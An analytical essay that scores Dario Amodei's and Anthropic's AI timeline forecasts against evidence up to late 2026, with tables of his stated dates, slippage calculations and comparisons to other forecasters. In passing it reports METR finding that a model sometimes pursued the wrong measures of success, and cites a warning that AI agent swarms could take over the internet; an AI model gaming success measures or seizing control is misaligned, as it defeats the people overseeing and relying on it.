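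In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find its upper limit. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success, and METR thought it probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks. Full and reliable automation is a higher standard than the calendar's, which is to succeed more often than not.

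A better comparison is the calendar's other example for June, in which AI usually succeeds at writing production-ready software for running a large model on an unfamiliar chip. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs in November but still failed 75% of complex coding tasks of this general kind. By Greenblatt's conversion, two weeks of real work is about 160 hours on METR's scale. At the current doubling rate, AI will reach that level in mid-2027, a year after the calendar's date.

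The calendar had AI doing most of a junior research engineer's job in September. That month, in an earlier post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The job titles are similar, but OpenAI meant an AI that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a researcher a few days, while the AI in the calendar usually finishes work that takes many months.

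The calendar has AI usually completing massive, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the Rust language's compiler in C, by about October or November. AI came close to this milestone early with the Bun rewrite, published in July, although an engineer supervised that work and two projects don't amount to "usually". AI has kept up with the calendar on work a computer can check but has fallen behind on work that requires somebody's judgment.

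Anthropic's own position is harder to establish. It hasn't published Claude's success rates on internal tasks of different lengths, which are what the calendar predicts. METR saw a good deal of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could therefore be further along than the table suggests, particularly if it has stronger models it hasn't released.

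Greenblatt was also wrong, but he underestimated progress. He expected December 2026 to look like the calendar's March, with AI usually managing a day's work and engineers working not quite twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, he also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He had said in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and the calendar, he would shorten his timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its. According to Redwood Research, he would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 15% if AI had kept to the calendar through June. It didn't, so by his reasoning the chance should be lower.

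Anthropic's window of "late 2026 or early 2027" has not closed. Greenblatt reads it as running to the end of April, and he would wait until July to call the prediction false. For it to come true, Claude would have to go from leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August to doing nearly all of it by the spring, and also match Nobel Prize winners in fields like biology. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. So even if the recent acceleration continues, Claude probably won't reach the predicted level until several months after the window closes.

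## How far the date, the bar and the confidence have moved

Anthropic's window of late 2026 or early 2027 is still open, but Amodei was giving later dates well before it began. How much later depends on which of his statements a critic compares. His most recent statement with a lead time came in June 2026, four months after New Delhi, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country of geniuses was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer".

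The table lists his main forecasts about AI's general ability, along with two that Anthropic made as a company.

| When and where | Capability bar | Lead time | Implied date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, to Patel | A "generally well educated human" in an hour's talk | Two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could happen" |
| June 2024, Oslo | "Better than most humans at most things" | Half a year to three and a half years | 2025 to 2027 | "A good chance" |
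| October 2024, essay | Powerful AI | At least 15 months | 2026 at the earliest | "Could", but perhaps much later |
| November 2024, to Fridman | Powerful AI | One to three years | 2026 or 2027, probably with a mild delay | "Not at all confident" |
| January 2025, Davos | "Better than us at almost everything" | Two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Relatively confident" |
| January 2025, DeepSeek post | "Almost all humans at almost all things" | One to three years | 2026 or 2027 | "Most likely" |
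| February 2025, Paris | Country of geniuses | One to three years, six at most | 2026 or 2027, 2030 at the latest | "Possibly", and "almost certainly" for the limit |
| March 2025, Anthropic's announcement | Powerful AI | About two years | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | Country of geniuses | Two to four years | March 2027 to March 2029 | "Maybe 70 or 80 percent" |
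| January 2026, Davos | Better than humans at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer | January 2027 to January 2028, or a little later | "Maybe" |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | 1–2 years, or "the next few" | January 2027 to January 2028, or about 2029 | "A decent chance", or "a very strong chance" |
| 13 February 2026, to Patel | Country of geniuses | One to two years, maybe one to three | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 | About 50%, and 90% within ten years |
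| 19 February 2026, New Delhi | "Most humans for most things" | "A small number of years" | No date | None given |
| May 2026, Anthropic's paper | Transformative AI | Up to two and a half years | 2028 at the latest | "We expect" |
| June 2026, essay | Powerful AI | "A year or two" | June 2027 to June 2028 | "Likely", if the scaling laws continue |
| 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Surpassing humans "in domain after domain" | None | Already under way | Stated as fact |

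### The date

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast is the easiest to start from because its window, "late 2026 or early 2027", has both a beginning and an end. The middle of that window is about January 2027. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the country of geniuses would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. The middle of the shorter window is August 2027, and that of the longer one is February 2028. The predicted date therefore moved 7 to 13 months later in the 11 months between the two statements.

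Dividing the movement by the time that passed gives a rate of slippage:

s = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the days of the two forecasts, and D₁ and D₂ are the dates they imply. A forecaster who keeps the same date scores 0, and one who always puts the event the same number of months away scores 1. Amodei scores between 0.6 and 1.2. In March 2025 he put powerful AI 22 months away, and 11 months later he put it 18 or 24 months away, so his date moved back by 7 or 13 months. The middle of the window he gave in June 2026 is December 2027, so his date had moved back 11 months in the 15 months since March 2025, a score of about 0.7.

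Amodei never gave a midpoint. Analysts use midpoints to compare windows of different widths, which assumes that the speaker had the middle of the window in mind. Several of his statements instead gave an earliest date, which is best compared with another earliest date. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The window he gave Patel began in February 2027, so by this comparison his forecast slipped by only about three months.

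Headlines make this harder because an earliest date is more exciting than a range. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarized this as "as soon as six months from now". That is accurate, but if no takeover has happened by April 2027, anyone who remembers only the six months will think Amodei was wrong.

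The choice of starting point matters even more than the choice of midpoint, because within seven weeks in early 2025 Amodei and his company gave forecasts whose midpoints are 14 months apart. The table shows the change from each forecast to what he told Patel a year later.

| Forecast in early 2025 | Midpoint | Change if "one to two years" | Change if "one to three years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek post: 2026–2027 | January 2027 | 7 months later | 13 months later |
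| Davos: two or three years | July 2027 | 1 month later | 7 months later |
| Anthropic's announcement: late 2026 or early 2027 | January 2027 | 7 months later | 13 months later |
| Council on Foreign Relations: two to four years | March 2028 | 7 months earlier | 1 month earlier |

Amodei's date has probably slipped, by several months and perhaps by a year. Measured from the estimate in the last row, it hasn't slipped at all. That is awkward for his critics, because the estimate is his own, came with a probability, and dates from four days after Anthropic wrote to the White House. But he gave it on a stage, and the written forecasts from that winter, including the one for Paris, all have midpoints around January 2027. The written forecasts deserve more weight because he or his staff had time to check them.

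Even an honest forecaster's median moves later with each month that passes without powerful AI, because the earliest dates are ruled out. Here the effect should have been tiny. If in March 2025 Amodei gave powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving by the following February, ruling that out moves his median from the 50th percentile of the original forecast to the 52.5th (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), probably a shift of weeks.

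The slip is harder to reconcile with his remark to Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected. If AI had advanced on schedule, the wait should have shrunk by 11 months, but measured against the March 2025 announcement it shrank by four at most. His margin of "a year or two" covers the difference, but a margin that wide would cover nearly any slip so far. Minutes after Amodei said one to three years, Patel asked him about the company's date. Amodei answered, "It actually all fits together," but the question was about data centers, and he never explained how the two dates fit.

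Amodei also moved the date once while appearing to repeat it. In January 2026 he restated his 2024 forecast as "1–2 years away", which kept the lead time the same and so moved the date from 2026 to 2027. In a footnote, he supported the restatement with AI's progress since the 2024 forecast. That progress is a reason to expect powerful AI, but it should also have shortened the wait.

I doubt he was hiding anything, since later in the essay he asks readers to imagine the country of geniuses appearing in about 2027. But someone who reads only the 2026 essay would not learn that the date had changed.

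### The bar

In January 2025 Amodei forecast AI smarter than "almost all humans at almost all things". In New Delhi, according to the CNBC-TV18 transcript, the bar was "most humans for most things", which is much lower. Suppose researchers compared AI with every adult at every kind of mental work. To beat more than half the people at more than half the tasks, AI would have to win at least a quarter of the comparisons (0.5 × 0.5). If "almost all" means 95%, it would have to win about nine tenths of them (0.95 × 0.95).

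Amodei probably had a country of geniuses in mind when he said "a small number of years", although read literally, his sentence both lowered the bar and dropped the date, a retreat on both counts. Six days earlier he had given even odds of a country of geniuses within one to three years. AI has to pass a lower bar no later than a higher one, so "a small number of years" would be a strangely long time to allow for an AI that only beats the average person. He also mentioned the geniuses in his next sentence.

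Amodei had used nearly the same phrase in Oslo in June 2024, but with the dates 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027. The "years" in his New Delhi forecast means at least two, so the new date can't be earlier than February 2028, after the whole Oslo window.

Amodei's formal definition of powerful AI hasn't changed since October 2024, but his summaries of it have been both weaker and stronger. Anthropic's version of March 2025 was slightly weaker. In the January 2026 essay he pictured 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner", and wrote in a footnote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be 1–2 years away. Three weeks later, in New Delhi, he again set the bar at most humans.

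The choice of definition affects how his forecast is scored. AI in December 2026 probably beats the average person at most mental tasks, so he could already claim success under the New Delhi wording, but he would be far from it under the January 2026 footnote. A forecaster who switches between definitions can usually find one that AI has just met, so it is fairest to judge him by the one he published and repeated.

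### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit was the one before New Delhi, a year earlier. In the Paris statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". In New Delhi he gave no year and no latest date.

The purposes of the two texts may explain this better than their formats do. The Paris statement is only about 600 words long, shorter than the five-minute speech at the New Delhi opening ceremony, yet it includes both dates. In Paris, Amodei was complaining that governments had missed an opportunity and asking them not to repeat the mistake at the next summit, so a deadline helped his case. At that next summit, in New Delhi, he was thanking the prime minister of a country where his company had just opened an office, and a deadline was less useful.

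His statements before and after the speech are better evidence that he hadn't given up on a date. He gave Patel his odds six days earlier, and in June he again wrote "a year or two". In one respect he sounded surer in New Delhi than in the Paris statement. In New Delhi he said without qualification that there "are only a small number of years", while the near date in the Paris statement was preceded by "possibly".

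His confidence in the outer limit of his forecast does seem to have slipped. He gave Patel a 90% chance of arrival within ten years, or by February 2036. On that figure, the chance of arrival by 2030 was at most 90% and presumably lower, and "almost certainly" is a strong phrase for that. But he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%" later in the interview, and Patel had chosen the ten-year period, so Amodei wasn't moving his limit to 2036.

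At the start of the year, Amodei still had a limit near 2030 in mind. Lockwood, who keeps a year-by-year list of such forecasts, quotes another line from the January essay, in which Amodei suspected that powerful AI would arrive "in much less than 5 years", with five years ending in January 2031. That is about the same limit as he gave in Paris, but he was less confident, writing "I suspect" instead of "almost certainly".

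The numbers he gave for shorter periods are hard to compare. In March 2025 he was 70 or 80% confident that powerful AI would arrive by March 2029. The following February he put the chance at about 50%, but his deadline could have been either February 2028 or February 2029. If he meant 2029, his confidence had fallen 20 to 30 points in under a year for almost the same deadline. If he meant 2028, it may not have fallen, because allowing another year would raise the 50%.

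In another footnote to the January essay, Amodei wrote that he had "gained increasing confidence in the trajectory of AI" and in the likelihood that it would surpass people across the board. That footnote is about whether this will happen, and his confidence that it will has risen from 50% in 2019 to 90% or more. On timing, he went from "not at all confident" in November 2024 to 70 or 80% four months later, and by early 2026 he gave roughly even odds for a somewhat nearer date.

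The June essay doesn't change this much. "Likely" might mean 60 to 80%, but he made it conditional on the scaling laws continuing. By Laplace's rule, a trend that has lasted ten years has an 85% chance (11/13) of lasting two more. Multiplying 60 to 80% by 85% gives 51 to 68%, which is about the same as or slightly higher than the odds he gave Patel.

### Always two or three years away

By the spring of 2025, critics were complaining that Amodei's date stayed two or three years away. He had given that lead time to Patel in August 2023 and repeated it at Davos in January 2025, so the implied date had moved by the 17 months that had passed. One critic compared him to Elon Musk, who had said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year off.

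Others replied that the two forecasts were about different things, since in 2023 Amodei predicted an AI that could talk like an educated person and in 2025 he predicted one that could do original science. The critic was unconvinced, because a well-educated human and a highly intelligent one sounded much the same to him and he had never heard Amodei explain the difference.

Amodei had explained the change in the bar twice. In the 2023 interview he warned that an AI able to pass for an educated person might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. In October 2024 he published six properties of powerful AI, most of which have nothing to do with conversation. The 2023 forecast more or less came true within the window he gave, and he replaced it with a harder one rather than pushing back its date.

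But a higher bar can only excuse the move from 2023 to 2024, because he has kept the same definition since October 2024. Measured to the middle of each window, he put powerful AI about 26 months away when he spoke to Fridman in November 2024, 23 months away in the DeepSeek post, 18 to 24 months away in the second Patel interview and 18 months away in June 2026. The wait is getting shorter, but by much less than the time that has passed. If it kept shrinking at its average rate since the Fridman interview, it would reach zero in about January 2030. At its average rate since the DeepSeek post, it would reach zero in the spring of 2031. This is a crude extrapolation from a handful of phrases, though the result is close to the limit he set in Paris.

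The charge fits best where he gave no number, because those forecasts set no fixed date to hold him to. In 2023 he suspected that the various thresholds would all come "within a few years". In November 2024 he told Fridman that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" to powerful AI arriving in the next few years. His phrase was "the next few" years again in January 2026, and "a small number of years" in New Delhi.

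Amodei sees steady progress along a curve, so each year ought to bring powerful AI a year closer and shorten his lead time. A constant lead time could be rational if he believed instead that powerful AI needed one more breakthrough, equally likely to come in any year. If the chance were 50% in any two-year period, he would have a 50% chance of having to repeat the forecast after two years and a 25% chance of having to repeat it again after four.

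His critics also distrust his motives, because a chief executive who is raising money benefits from a date near enough to excite investors but too far away to check yet. One of his defenders answered that it is reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. The critics have a point about incentives, but nobody can work out the right date from them. Incentives also don't explain why he told Fridman that he wasn't at all confident, at a time when Anthropic needed money just as badly.

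Nineteen months of forecasts is too short a record to show that Amodei's predicted date will always move later. Musk's critics had ten years of forecasts to judge. Early 2028 will be a better time to assess Amodei's record. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by February 2028 and he again says it is one to two years away, the middle of his window will have moved from January 2027 to August 2029. That would be a shift of 31 months in 35 months, or about 0.9 months per month, and would make the comparison with Musk compelling.

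### Other people's forecasts

Other heads of AI companies have lately moved toward Amodei's dates. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, according to Lockwood. If he meant 2,000 to 3,000 days, that is between the spring of 2030 and the end of 2032. In New Delhi, however, he spoke of data centers holding most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. Lockwood also lists a forecast by Hassabis that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. At Davos in January 2026 Hassabis gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and by October he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Forecasters outside the companies give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel in April and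 May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, said 2047. Part of the gap could come from the word "every", since AI would miss the bar if it fell short in a single occupation. But powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, does everything a remote worker can do, better than the most capable people alive, and would meet the panel's standard in nearly every occupation, so most of the twenty-year gap is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.
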